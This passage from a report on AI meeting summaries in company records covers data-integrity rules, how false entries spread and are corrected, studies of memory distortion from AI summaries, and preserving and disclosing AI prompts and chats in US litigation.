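Drug manufacturers have had to follow strict rules on original data for much longer. Regulators summarize these rules as ALCOA, which means that data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance on manufacturing rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses "data integrity" for all five. This is broader than integrity in records management, since an unaltered file containing a false number has integrity in the records manager's sense but not in the FDA's.

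Under one of three FDA rules closely relevant to AI summaries, staff may not write a measurement on scrap paper, copy it into the permanent notebook and then throw the paper away. A company does much the same when it deletes a recording after AI has summarized it.

The second rule concerns chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and shows each as a peak on a graph. An analyst can adjust the software afterwards and make a peak look larger or smaller. A laboratory that does this has to keep every result, not only the last. Someone who generates three versions of a meeting summary and files the one that reads best has done something similar, and a later reader would want to know what the other two contained.

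The FDA also forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired answer. A manager who didn't like the word "conditional" could similarly have an AI notetaker regenerate a summary until the word disappeared, which would take only a few clicks. The FDA recommends that the people who can alter files and settings be independent of the people responsible for the content. In an office, the meeting's host often controls both the recording and the summary, and can delete them.

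PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a draft revision of the European rules on documentation, defines the original record as the first capture of information. For an online meeting, that would be the recording, and the AI summary would be derived data. Under the draft, companies should be able to reconstruct every step from the recording to the summary. Companies would also remain accountable when AI produces or processes a record, so a manufacturer could not blame its vendor.

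European regulators are still deciding how much to allow language models in this work. The draft *Annex 22* would bar them from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, it would make a qualified person responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

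Some of those comments favored allowing generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) notice *Good manufacturing practice* describes a summer 2026 workshop on what safeguards could make that acceptable. The questions for experts included how a manufacturer can track changes to a model that a cloud vendor controls. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) put its publication in early 2027.

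The Pharmaceutical Online article also gives a good practical reason to keep outputs searchable. Its writer, the consultant Sachin Bhandari, advised a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved each rating, and each looked plausible. The team noticed that one site never received a "high" only when it compared several months of ratings by site. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, and the words it associated with danger never came up at this site, which did packaging. A company could use the same kind of comparison to discover that a notetaker turns proposals into decisions only under one template or after one model update, provided that its provenance entries record the template and the version.

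Applying all of these rules to ordinary meetings would be excessive. A test result can decide whether a dangerous batch reaches patients, and a factory instrument doesn't record employees' private remarks, as a meeting recording can. But the scrap-paper rule makes sense when a summary commits the company to a payment.

### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

A hash in a provenance entry identifies the exact file the entry refers to. If the company deletes its copy of a meeting recording and an attendee turns out to have downloaded it, a matching hash can still show that the download is the same file. US courts accept certificates that authenticate electronic copies by matching hashes.

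A digital signature links a file to a person or organization. The signer's software hashes the file and transforms the hash with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed this exact file. Many office signatures are simpler, such as a click on "approve" by a logged-in user. The FDA accepts electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones if controls securely link them to the record and identify the signer, which rules out shared logins. *Chapter 4* adds that it should be clear whether a signature stands for review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A signature on an AI summary could mean any of these if its meaning isn't stated.

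Content credentials attach a signed history to a file, using an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others support. The history can list the tool that made the file, the material it started from and the edits that later tools made. Content credentials work well for images, video and finished documents but poorly for summaries, because people copy the text into an email or a contract tracker and the credentials stay with the original file.

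| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file, and when |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed this exact content | Whether the signer read it, or whether someone else had the key |
| Time stamp from an outside service | The content existed by a certain time | How long before that it existed |
| Content credentials | A named tool or organization vouched for this history of the file | Steps in tools that don't support the standard, and anything that happened after someone removed the credentials |

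None of these methods compares a summary with its source. They also can't show that two different files contain the same conversation. If the supplier recorded the same call on its own system, both recordings would contain the same sentence about the $240,000, but their hashes would be completely different. Someone would have to play both to find out whether they agree. Converting the company's own recording to another format would also change its hash completely.

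## Finding and correcting false entries in institutional memory

A false entry spreads because people rely on the file, as they are meant to. In the supplier's case, suppose a finance analyst preparing the budget six weeks after the meeting sees the payment listed as approved in the contract file and enters $240,000 as committed spending. In June, a new manager asks the company's AI assistant, which answers from the company's files, whether the company has agreed to pay the supplier.

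| Step | Wording | Where the wording came from |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | The company could pay $240,000 if the legal team clears the clause. | The manager |
| Contract file | Payment of $240,000: approved | The AI notetaker |
| Budget paper | Committed spending: $240,000 | The contract file |
| Assistant's answer | Yes. The contract file lists the payment as approved, and the budget confirms it. | The contract file and the budget paper |

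The analyst copied the figure correctly, and the assistant's answer matches both documents. The budget paper looks to the new manager like a second source for the approval, but it adds no evidence because all the analyst knew about the payment was what was in the contract file. Suppose each document has a 2% chance of being wrong on a point like this. Two independent documents would both be wrong one time in 2,500. If one copies the other, both are wrong one time in 50, the same as for a single document.

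If the new manager pastes the answer into a handover note, the next search can return three documents with the same answer. A short reference in the budget paper, such as "from the contract file, summary of March 3", would show readers that the first two share a source. By June nobody can check the recording because the company's system deleted it in early May.

### Asking the people who were there

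If the recording is gone, reviewers can ask the people who attended. But most of them will have read the summary by then, and reading it may have changed what they remember.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether misleading summaries distort memory, using an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 331 participants watched the car approach either a stop sign or a yield sign. They read a summary of the video 24 to 48 hours later, and some of the summaries named the wrong sign. When asked which sign they had seen, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. Neither being told that AI had written the summary nor distrusting AI protected participants.

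Participants remembered some of the video. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night. The researchers edited the wrong sign into the AI summaries, according to the same article, so the experiment shows how a plausible error affects memory, not how often AI makes one. A manager may remember a $240,000 offer better than a volunteer remembers a road sign in a 25-second clip, but the company is asking after three months instead of two days.

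The researchers separately asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 of them left out the collision. The test used only two short animations and one prompt, so this isn't a general error rate, and summarizing video is a different task from summarizing a transcript. But here too, the omitted detail was the most important one.

Some evidence suggests that people can protect their memories from misinformation in AI-generated reports. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired memory of the incident, but actively looking for errors in the report or watching body-camera footage largely reduced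 the effect. The researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously describes the protection as partial.

An investigator should therefore ask attendees for their own account before showing them the summary, and note whether they had already read it. If they had, their agreement with it is weak evidence. A memory that contradicts the summary is less likely to come from reading it, though once the supplier asks for money, the manager has a reason to remember a condition. An email that someone sent right after the meeting, before the summary arrived, would be better evidence than either recollection.

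The investigator also has to find out whether AI wrote the false line, because if it did, other summaries from the same tool may contain the same kind of error. Staff may not know. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each solution. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where the ideas and the wording had come from. The table gives the participants' accuracy, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

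| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row most closely matches an employee who rewrites an AI summary in their own words. Participants in that situation correctly identified where the idea came from less than half the time, yet rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average. Writing the sentence themselves apparently made them feel that the idea was theirs too.

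These were quick ideas that nobody had to act on, so the percentages won't apply to contracts. Still, a company that asks its staff in December which of the year's entries came from AI will get many wrong answers, some given confidently. Recording each entry's source when it is written is much more reliable.

### Invented content in official papers

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England briefed a local safety advisory group on a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, says the briefing underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi's fans. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that the briefing cited an earlier UK match between Maccabi and West Ham that inspectors say never took place.

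A list of past fixtures is enough to show that a match didn't happen, but tracing the claim to its source took much longer. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. Guildford acknowledged this in a letter to MPs weeks after his denials, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports. On January 14, 2026, the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

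In a statement to Parliament, published by Westminster Brief, the home secretary said that other claims about the fans, besides the invented match, were exaggerated or untrue, and that the chief inspector had called the force's record keeping "poor". It would therefore be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. But if a note beside the match had named Copilot as the source, senior officers would have known where the claim came from before they answered questions about it.

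In August 2026 the IOPC said it was investigating Guildford, who had left the post by then, along with three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The allegation covers what happened after the search as well as the search itself, and most organizations have no procedure for an employee who realizes that a wrong answer is already in a colleague's draft.

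Errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government came to light because a reader knew the field. The firm had reviewed a system for penalizing welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a nonexistent book to a real law professor. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The corrected report disclosed the use of a language model, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

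In both cases, outsiders could check the false claim against public information, but they have no such way to check whether the manager said "if" in the supplier's meeting. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent invented matches and books relative to dropped conditions.

### Looking for errors already on file

The comparison that exposed these errors also works inside a company, as long as the second record comes from a separate source. An approved payment should have a signed authorization, and a board decision should appear in the board's own minutes. The company in the supplier's case could list every contract-file entry that records an approval above $50,000 and look for a signed authorization for each one. The entry for the supplier's $240,000 would have none, so someone would have to ask why.

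Comparing the budget with the contract file would have found nothing wrong, because the analyst took the figure from the contract file. An automatic comparison can easily check thousands of entries against the files they were copied from and report that the files agree.

Checking entries against other systems works well for payments and formal decisions. It won't show that a summary merged different opinions or left out an objection, because no other system records them. To catch these errors, a company depends largely on people who notice something odd, so it needs to give them an easy way to report it. A new manager who suspects an error in a predecessor's file often has no obvious person to tell.

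### Correcting the supplier's entry

Suppose someone notices the mismatch on June 15. The records officer should mark the entry as disputed that day, before anyone has worked out what happened. Otherwise someone could pay the supplier during the investigation.

The officer then finds out what the remaining evidence can support. The recording no longer exists, the company has no signed authorization, and the legal team says it has not cleared the clause. The manager remembers making a conditional offer. The correction should say this much and no more:

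> **This entry was corrected on June 18, 2026. The word "approved" below is unreliable.** The company has no authorization for this payment, and the legal team has not cleared the indemnity clause. On June 17, after reading this summary, the manager said they recalled a conditional offer. The recording no longer exists. The original entry reads "Payment of $240,000 to the supplier: approved."

The correction comes first because many readers stop at the line they were looking for. The original wording stays underneath, with the officer's name and the evidence linked in the file's history. Nothing shows that anyone approved the payment, even with a condition, so replacing "approved" with "approved subject to legal review" would also be a guess.

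Next, the officer looks for documents that draw on the entry. Links and references are the easiest to follow, and the contract file's access log shows who opened it after March 3. A text search for "$240,000" and the supplier's name will find the budget paper but miss a forecast containing "supplier dispute settled", which repeats the error without the sum or the word "approved".

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) illustrates the same problem in language models. After training on posts containing a misleading story about arson arrests during wildfires, models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. They could also repeat the story without its original number. The paper notes that human memory similarly keeps the gist of a claim longer than its exact figures. The officer should therefore search for the entry's meaning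 as well as its wording, then repeat the search for every copy found, because the budget paper may itself have been copied.

The officer notifies everyone who opened the entry or received a document based on it. Notifying only staff who say they relied on the summary would miss those who don't realize it influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews, the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them as such.

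The correction notice has to name the error so that the analyst knows what to change, as in "The $240,000 in your budget paper is not an approved payment." A general warning about AI is as weak after an error as before it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, and Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* reports that it had no effect.

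Even specific corrections generally reduce the influence of false information without removing it. The officer should therefore check that the budget paper has changed rather than rely on the analyst to remember the correction. If anyone has already paid the supplier or promised to, the notice should also go to whoever can deal with the payment or commitment.

### Getting the error out of the assistant

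Correcting the file may not correct the assistant's answer. Many AI search tools take their passages from an index, a separate searchable copy of the files. If the index is out of date, the assistant will keep retrieving the old text. Even an updated index can return the original wording without the correction if the two end up in different passages.

Companies can avoid this by keeping the original wording in the records system, where people can read it, but leaving it out of the assistant's index. If the software can't do that, the warning and the false wording should go in the same sentence, as in "This entry wrongly listed the payment as approved," so they are unlikely to end up in separate passages.

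In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) discuss what happens to an employee's knowledge once workplace AI systems absorb it. They point out that copies, passages, indexes and caches (temporary stores) can multiply until nobody can list them all. An organization can remove the copies it knows about, but removal is incomplete unless it has kept a record of the copying. Their argument is conceptual, but it applies equally to a false entry. Summaries built from several sources are harder to repair than copies, because the false claim may have merged with true ones.

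If the company has trained a model on its files, deleting a file or rebuilding the index won't remove what the model learned from it. Ekelhart and colleagues describe full retraining as costly and the cheaper methods of making a model forget as hard to verify. This is a good reason to let an assistant look up facts that change, such as the status of a payment, instead of training them into a model.

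As a final test, the officer should ask the assistant the new manager's question again, in several wordings. The officer should do this from an ordinary employee's account, because a records officer may have access to files that other staff can't see. The officer should also check saved chats, since an employee may reopen the June conversation and find the old "yes".

### Why not just overwrite it

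Overwriting a false entry has some appeal because it takes a minute and keeps people from copying the false sentence from the record. If the sentence stays visible, readers may also remember it without the correction.

But in the supplier's case, overwriting would make the analyst look careless. The payment would appear as conditional in the contract file and committed in the budget paper, and the obvious explanation would be that the analyst had misread the file. The company might retrain the analyst and leave the notetaker unchanged. It also couldn't explain why other people acted as they did between March and June, because the version of the document they relied on would no longer exist.

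An audit trail might record that someone changed the file, but many logs don't store the old text. If the supplier later produces a copy that says "approved", the company's version will look like an attempt to hide the approval, even though the change was correct. A visible correction made in June, months before the lawsuit, would put the company in a much stronger position.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The organization normally has a month to respond. It must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The supplier couldn't use this right, because it is a company and the entry concerns a payment. An employee probably could if a summary wrongly listed them as opposing a purchase.

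The right to correction doesn't usually require an organization to erase all trace of its mistake. The UK's data protection regulator gives the example of a wrong diagnosis. The patient's record should probably show both the diagnosis and the later finding, because both are part of what happened, as long as the current finding is clear. In the United States, the Privacy Act lets people ask federal agencies to amend records about them. If the agency refuses, the person can add a statement of disagreement.

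Leaving the old wording visible is harder to justify when it is damaging. If an AI summary invents an accusation of theft, every colleague who opens the file will read it, even if a correction appears above it. The organization should remove the accusation from the working file, restrict access to any copy it has good reason to keep, and record in a note that it removed an inaccurate statement, when it did so, and who authorized it. The note keeps the change traceable without repeating the accusation.

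### How fast errors build up

There is little direct evidence on how quickly false entries accumulate in company knowledge bases. The test by Laban and colleagues measured damage from repeated edits to single documents, not errors spreading between them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of AI systems with long-term memory, comes closer. It predicts that its own summarizing method will get worse as stored claims accumulate and contradict one another, because nothing reconciles new information with old summaries, but it does not measure this decline.

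A simple calculation shows what would matter. Let *N* be the number of false entries on file, *a* the number that get past review each month, *c* the share that someone copies into a new document each month, and *r* the share that the organization corrects or deletes. Next month's total is then

(1 + c − r)N + a.

In the earlier example, an organization produced 10,000 AI summaries a month, and 80 false records got past review. Suppose 2% of the false entries on file produce a new copy each month. If the organization removes 5% of them a month, the total levels off at about 2,700. If it removes only 1%, the files hold about 6,500 false entries after five years, and the number is still rising faster each month. Better review before filing reduces how many false records get in, but it can't stop the growth while the copying rate stays above the removal rate.

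The 2%, 5% and 1% are invented. An organization could estimate its own copying rate by recording, for each error it corrects, how old the entry was and how many copies it found. The estimate would probably be too high, because people are more likely to notice an error that has spread to ten documents than one in a document nobody has opened since the meeting.

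## Preserving and producing AI material in a lawsuit

Once an organization can foresee a lawsuit, its retention schedule no longer justifies deleting material relevant to the dispute. Organizations can easily miss this with AI material, because much of it is stored on vendors' systems and automatically deleted on schedules that their lawyers may not know about.

### When the duty to preserve begins

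In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence comes from earlier court decisions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers what a judge may do when a party loses electronic information, but it doesn't create the duty, as Grimm (2015) explains on the Federal Judicial Center's website.

Many courts hold that the duty to preserve information begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which can be months before anyone sues. The committee that drafted the current rule, whose notes appear in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, tells judges to consider how much notice a party had that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant. It also warns them not to rely on hindsight, because early warnings often give little idea of what the dispute will be about.

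A letter from the supplier's lawyers demanding $240,000 would start the duty to preserve records at once. An email from the supplier's sales director asking when "the approved payment" will arrive is harder to classify. It looks routine to an accounts clerk, but a company that knows its legal team hasn't cleared the payment should expect a dispute.

The duty to preserve evidence is separate from ordinary retention rules. According to the committee, a party that fails to keep something its own policy or a regulation required has not necessarily failed in its duty to the other side of a lawsuit. A broker that deletes a communication after one year may face SEC penalties even if it had no duty to preserve the communication for an opponent whose claim nobody could have foreseen.

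### What a legal hold has to name

A traditional legal hold is a notice to employees. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026; ESI is electronically stored information) explains that this may fail for AI material because the vendor's settings can keep deleting chats and logs even when employees obey the notice. The hold therefore also has to reach the people who control those settings. Many cloud AI tools have short deletion periods by default, according to Bush's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*.

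The table shows what a hold in the supplier's case would need to cover.

| Material | How it could disappear | What the hold should require |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | The notetaker deletes them on day 60 | The administrator exempts both from deletion and exports a copy |
| Every version of the summary, including emailed copies | Someone edits or regenerates it | Staff stop editing, and IT saves each version |
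| Prompts, templates and settings | A new template replaces the old one | The administrator exports the version used on March 3 |
| Questions to the company's AI assistant about the supplier, with its answers | The chat retention setting removes them | IT suspends deletion for the people involved |
| Access and activity logs | They expire, often after 180 days | IT exports the relevant entries |
| Chats in personal AI accounts | The employee or the vendor deletes them | Employees disclose the accounts and save the chats unchanged |

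Material in personal accounts is the hardest to preserve because the company can't change the accounts' settings. Esquire Solutions' *Managing AI Data in Pretrial Discovery* gives the example of an employee who drafts a work email in a personal ChatGPT account, which leaves the conversation on a system the company doesn't control. Mondaq's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* advises telling employees to disclose such tools and not to edit the material or copy it selectively. But an employee who broke company policy by using a personal account has a reason to keep quiet. The company will probably learn more if it asks about the dispute first and deals with discipline later.

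A hold doesn't have to stop all deletion across the company. The committee asks for reasonable steps, not perfection, and accepts a cheaper method if it works substantially as well as a costlier one. Exporting one recording is easy, but finding every other meeting where someone mentioned the supplier takes longer, and the older recordings will be deleted sooner.

Saving a few chosen documents isn't enough either. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in a dispute between the drug distributor H.D. Smith and Cincinnati Insurance over coverage for opioid lawsuits. Cincinnati issued one litigation hold, which did not suspend its automatic deletion of emails and underwriting records. It argued that its staff had saved the relevant emails to its claims system, but the court rejected this because the inboxes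 were gone and nobody could search them for anything the staff had left out. A company that saves an AI summary but lets the recording be deleted after a threat of litigation would have much the same problem.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

A judge applying Rule 37(e) to a lost recording works through these questions:

1. **Is electronic information missing?** Losing one copy is often harmless if another exists.
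2. **Should the party have preserved it?** The rule doesn't apply if the party lost the information before the duty began.
3. **Did the party fail to take reasonable steps?** A flood or a failed cloud service may excuse the loss, though the judge can ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it.
4. **Can anyone restore or replace it?** If so, the judge should take no further measures.
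5. **Did the loss harm another party's case?** The judge may then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
6. **Did the party intend to keep the information from its opponent?** Only then may the judge presume that the information was unfavorable, tell a jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

A judge who finds intent doesn't need to make a separate finding of harm. The judge isn't required to impose a severe sanction, and the committee says lesser measures should be enough when the lost information was relatively unimportant.

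Before 2015, some federal courts let juries presume that evidence a party had lost through negligence was unfavorable to that party. The committee ended this because carelessness can also destroy evidence that would have helped the party that lost it. In the supplier's case, for example, the recording shows that the manager did not approve the payment without conditions. If the company carelessly loses the recording and the judge tells the jury to presume that it was unfavorable, the jury will wrongly presume that the manager did.

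When a party loses evidence, the measures a court orders to cure the harm can still hurt that party's case. In *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics*, a wrongful termination case over an alleged physical altercation, the company lost a video recording. According to Sidley's *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics U.S., Inc*, the judge decided in 2022 that the jury would hear findings of fact about how the recording was lost and be told what it might infer. A judge may also exclude a piece of evidence because the lost material might have contradicted it.

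Courts can impose the most severe sanctions on either side. Illinois State Bar Association's *Pable v. Chicago Transit Authority* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's lawsuit because of deleted evidence and his lawyer's misconduct.

### If the supplier threatens to sue on day 45

Suppose the supplier's lawyers write to the company on April 17, 2026, 45 days after the meeting. The company then has 15 days before its system deletes the recording. If the letter reaches the legal team and an administrator exempts the file in time, the company keeps its best evidence. It can play the manager's sentence, including the "if", and the supplier has to explain why a conditional offer entitles it to $240,000.

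Now suppose the letter sits in the sales department for a week. The legal team then emails staff not to delete anything, but nobody contacts the notetaker's administrator, and the recording and transcript are deleted on May 2. The company had a duty to preserve them and probably failed to take reasonable steps. If an attendee downloaded the recording, or the supplier made its own, the court can get a replacement and will take no further action over the loss.

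If the lost recording can't be replaced, the two sides will argue about the harm from losing it. The supplier will say it would have confirmed the approval, and the company will say it would have disproved it. Rule 37(e) doesn't put the burden of proof on either side, so the judge has discretion over how to assess the harm.

The supplier might ask the judge to bar the manager from testifying about the condition, since the lost recording could have contradicted that testimony. That would probably go too far if the manager's memory is the only evidence for the company's main defense, because the committee notes, as reproduced by e-Discovery Team, warn against barring all evidence on a central defense without a finding of intent. The judge is more likely to let the jury hear about the deletion. Jurors would then learn that the company let the recording be deleted two weeks after a legal threat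 and kept a summary that reads "approved".

A single missed setting looks more like carelessness than intent. Sidley's *September's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) reports a New York case in which a defendant added people to its litigation hold three days after it had lost their data. The court granted sanctions but found no intent to deprive the other side of the data, because the defendant credibly explained the delay.

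Cincinnati Insurance had no such explanation. Its duty to preserve evidence began in 2012 with an earlier, very similar lawsuit. According to Morgan Lewis, it failed to suspend deletion then, after a finding that it had to defend H.D. Smith, after the second lawsuit in 2022, and after discovery orders in that case. The court inferred intent from this pattern, without needing an email that ordered the destruction of evidence. It ordered that the jury be instructed to presume the lost evidence was unfavorable, and made Cincinnati pay H.D. Smith's costs of bringing the motion. It refused to strike the insurer's defenses because enough evidence remained for H.D. Smith to argue its case. A company that leaves its AI notetaker's deletion timer running through several warnings could face the same inference.

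### If the first threat comes in month nine

If nobody could foresee a dispute until the supplier wrote in month nine, the company had no duty in May to keep the recording, and Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to its loss.

*Johnson v. Tuskegee University* involved similar facts. Russell Johnson, a doctoral student, joined a recorded Zoom meeting in 2022 about resolving his complaints against the university. He sued in June 2024 and asked for the recording. Favro's *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings* reports that the university's settings had deleted it after 60 days and that a search of employees' emails and computers found no copy. In August 2025, the trial court refused to impose sanctions, finding that the university had deleted the recording before a lawsuit was foreseeable.

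The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in *Johnson v. Tuskegee University* on February 13, 2026. The judges found no evidence that the university knew a lawsuit was coming and noted that Johnson had not explained why the recording would have hurt the university. They relied on the absence of bad faith and did not cite Rule 37(e). The opinion is unpublished, so later courts don't have to follow it.

Companies should be careful about relying on this case. The university's top lawyer attended the meeting, which was about a student's formal complaints, so another judge might well decide that a lawsuit was foreseeable that day. When a lawyer joins a meeting because of a complaint, someone should decide whether to keep the recording before the timer deletes it.

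In *Malhotra v. CVS Health Corporation*, an employee who alleged discrimination wanted videos and messages from Microsoft Teams. CVS kept videos of Teams meetings only if a user chose to record them, and it deleted messages after 90 days. A magistrate judge recommended denying sanctions, and the district judge agreed in August 2025. Even on the view most favorable to the employee, the material was gone at least two months before CVS had a duty to keep it.

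Neither case involved AI summaries or transcripts. Favro argues that the same reasoning applies to them, and recommends deletion schedules for them too. That advice is sound as long as a company applies its schedule consistently. HaystackID's *The Discovery Mismatch* warns that letting employees choose which meeting records to keep invites questions about their motives, even if they chose before any dispute arose.

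A court would look at each lost item separately. Suppose the company discovered in June that nobody had authorized the payment, and knew the supplier was expecting it. A judge could find that the duty to preserve evidence began then. The deletion of the recording in May would still be blameless, but the company could be at fault for letting the notetaker's log expire at the end of August.

The supplier's letter also limits how the company may clean up its own files. Before staff remove the false "approved" from the AI assistant's index, they have to save copies of the index entry and of the chats in which the assistant repeated it. Those chats include the assistant's wrong "yes" to the new manager in June, which is also evidence.

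### Prompts and chat logs as evidence

K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) concludes from recent decisions that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are discoverable. In *In re OpenAI*, a copyright case in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on December 2, 2025, to produce millions of chat logs, including users' prompts and the model's responses. Esquire Solutions reports that she applied the ordinary test for discovery and did not exempt the logs for being new. The discovery lawyer Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, says that OpenAI lost most of its disputes over such material and had to produce it.

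OpenAI is an unusual party because its chat logs record the product at issue in the lawsuit. In a contract dispute, a request for every prompt a company's staff ever typed should fail as disproportionate, but the company would find it much harder to resist a request for the prompt and first output behind one disputed summary.

A dispute in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* concerns how far this extends to expert witnesses. The foundation, an environmental group, says Shell and others failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for storms and rising seas. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and her assistant used OpenAI's models to narrow millions of Shell's documents to a set she could read. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish granted Shell's request for the prompts. According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's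 AI Prompts* (2026), this appears to be the first federal decision of its kind.

The foundation lost on three points:

- It argued that an expert's prompts are outside discovery. The judge held that an expert's method is open to discovery, and that choosing which documents to read was part of hers.
- Both sides had agreed not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". The judge said such an agreement must be "quite clear", and this one didn't mention prompts.
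- The foundation said that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, and that Shell already had them. But her assistant had written of "prompts" in a sworn declaration, which gave Shell a reason to doubt this.

The foundation had to disclose any prompts or swear that none existed. Dechert notes that the judge warned of possible sanctions if a sworn denial proved untrue.

Oreskes testified that the AI filtered the documents by keyword, that she read every document it returned, and that it wrote nothing in her report. Her testimony is a good answer to concerns about fabrication, but it doesn't address what the AI left out. Twigger points out in *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence* that a language model interprets a request instead of matching its exact words, so different wording can return different documents. Without the prompts, Shell can't easily test whether the wording favored documents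 that helped the foundation.

The foundation objected on June 2. It argued that the judge had used too broad a standard for experts, that Shell had never served the formal requests that would make the order enforceable, and that the motion came too late. The next day, District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold. Shell opposed the pause, arguing that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (eDiscovery Today, 2026). The order was still on hold in July, when Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* described the question as still developing. Anyone who hires an expert in the meantime should assume that the expert's prompts may have to be disclosed.

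### When privilege protects AI chats

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection can each allow a party to withhold AI chats from an opponent. The privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers to get or give legal advice, and sharing them with an outsider usually ends it. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares for a lawsuit. It is harder to lose than the privilege, because it generally ends only if the party discloses the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

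On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether material a litigant had prepared with a chatbot was protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges had used the consumer version of Claude to prepare notes on his defense, which included information from his lawyers. The FBI found the notes when it searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. According to Proskauer, a law firm that compared the rulings, it counted against Heppner that his lawyers had not told him to use Claude and that its privacy policy let Anthropic train on his chats and disclose them to regulators. Sending the notes to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

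In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment lawsuit had used ChatGPT to work on her case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make her hand over the material. He treated it as work product and reasoned that using ChatGPT did not disclose it to an opponent, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". He also thought the request had little relevance and was disproportionate to the case. In March, the court in *Morgan v. V2X* gave the same protection to another self-represented litigant in a Colorado employment discrimination case.

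| Case | Who used the AI | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Notes on his defense | No protection |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work on her own case | Work product |
| *Morgan* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work on the plaintiff's own case | Work product |
| *Conservation Law Foundation* | An expert witness and her assistant | Choosing documents for a report | Disclosure ordered, now on hold |

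Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on who wrote the prompts, for what purpose and under what terms of service. These factors explain most of the difference in outcomes. Someone without a lawyer does the lawyer's job, so their chats resemble a lawyer's notes, whereas Heppner had lawyers but used AI without going through them.

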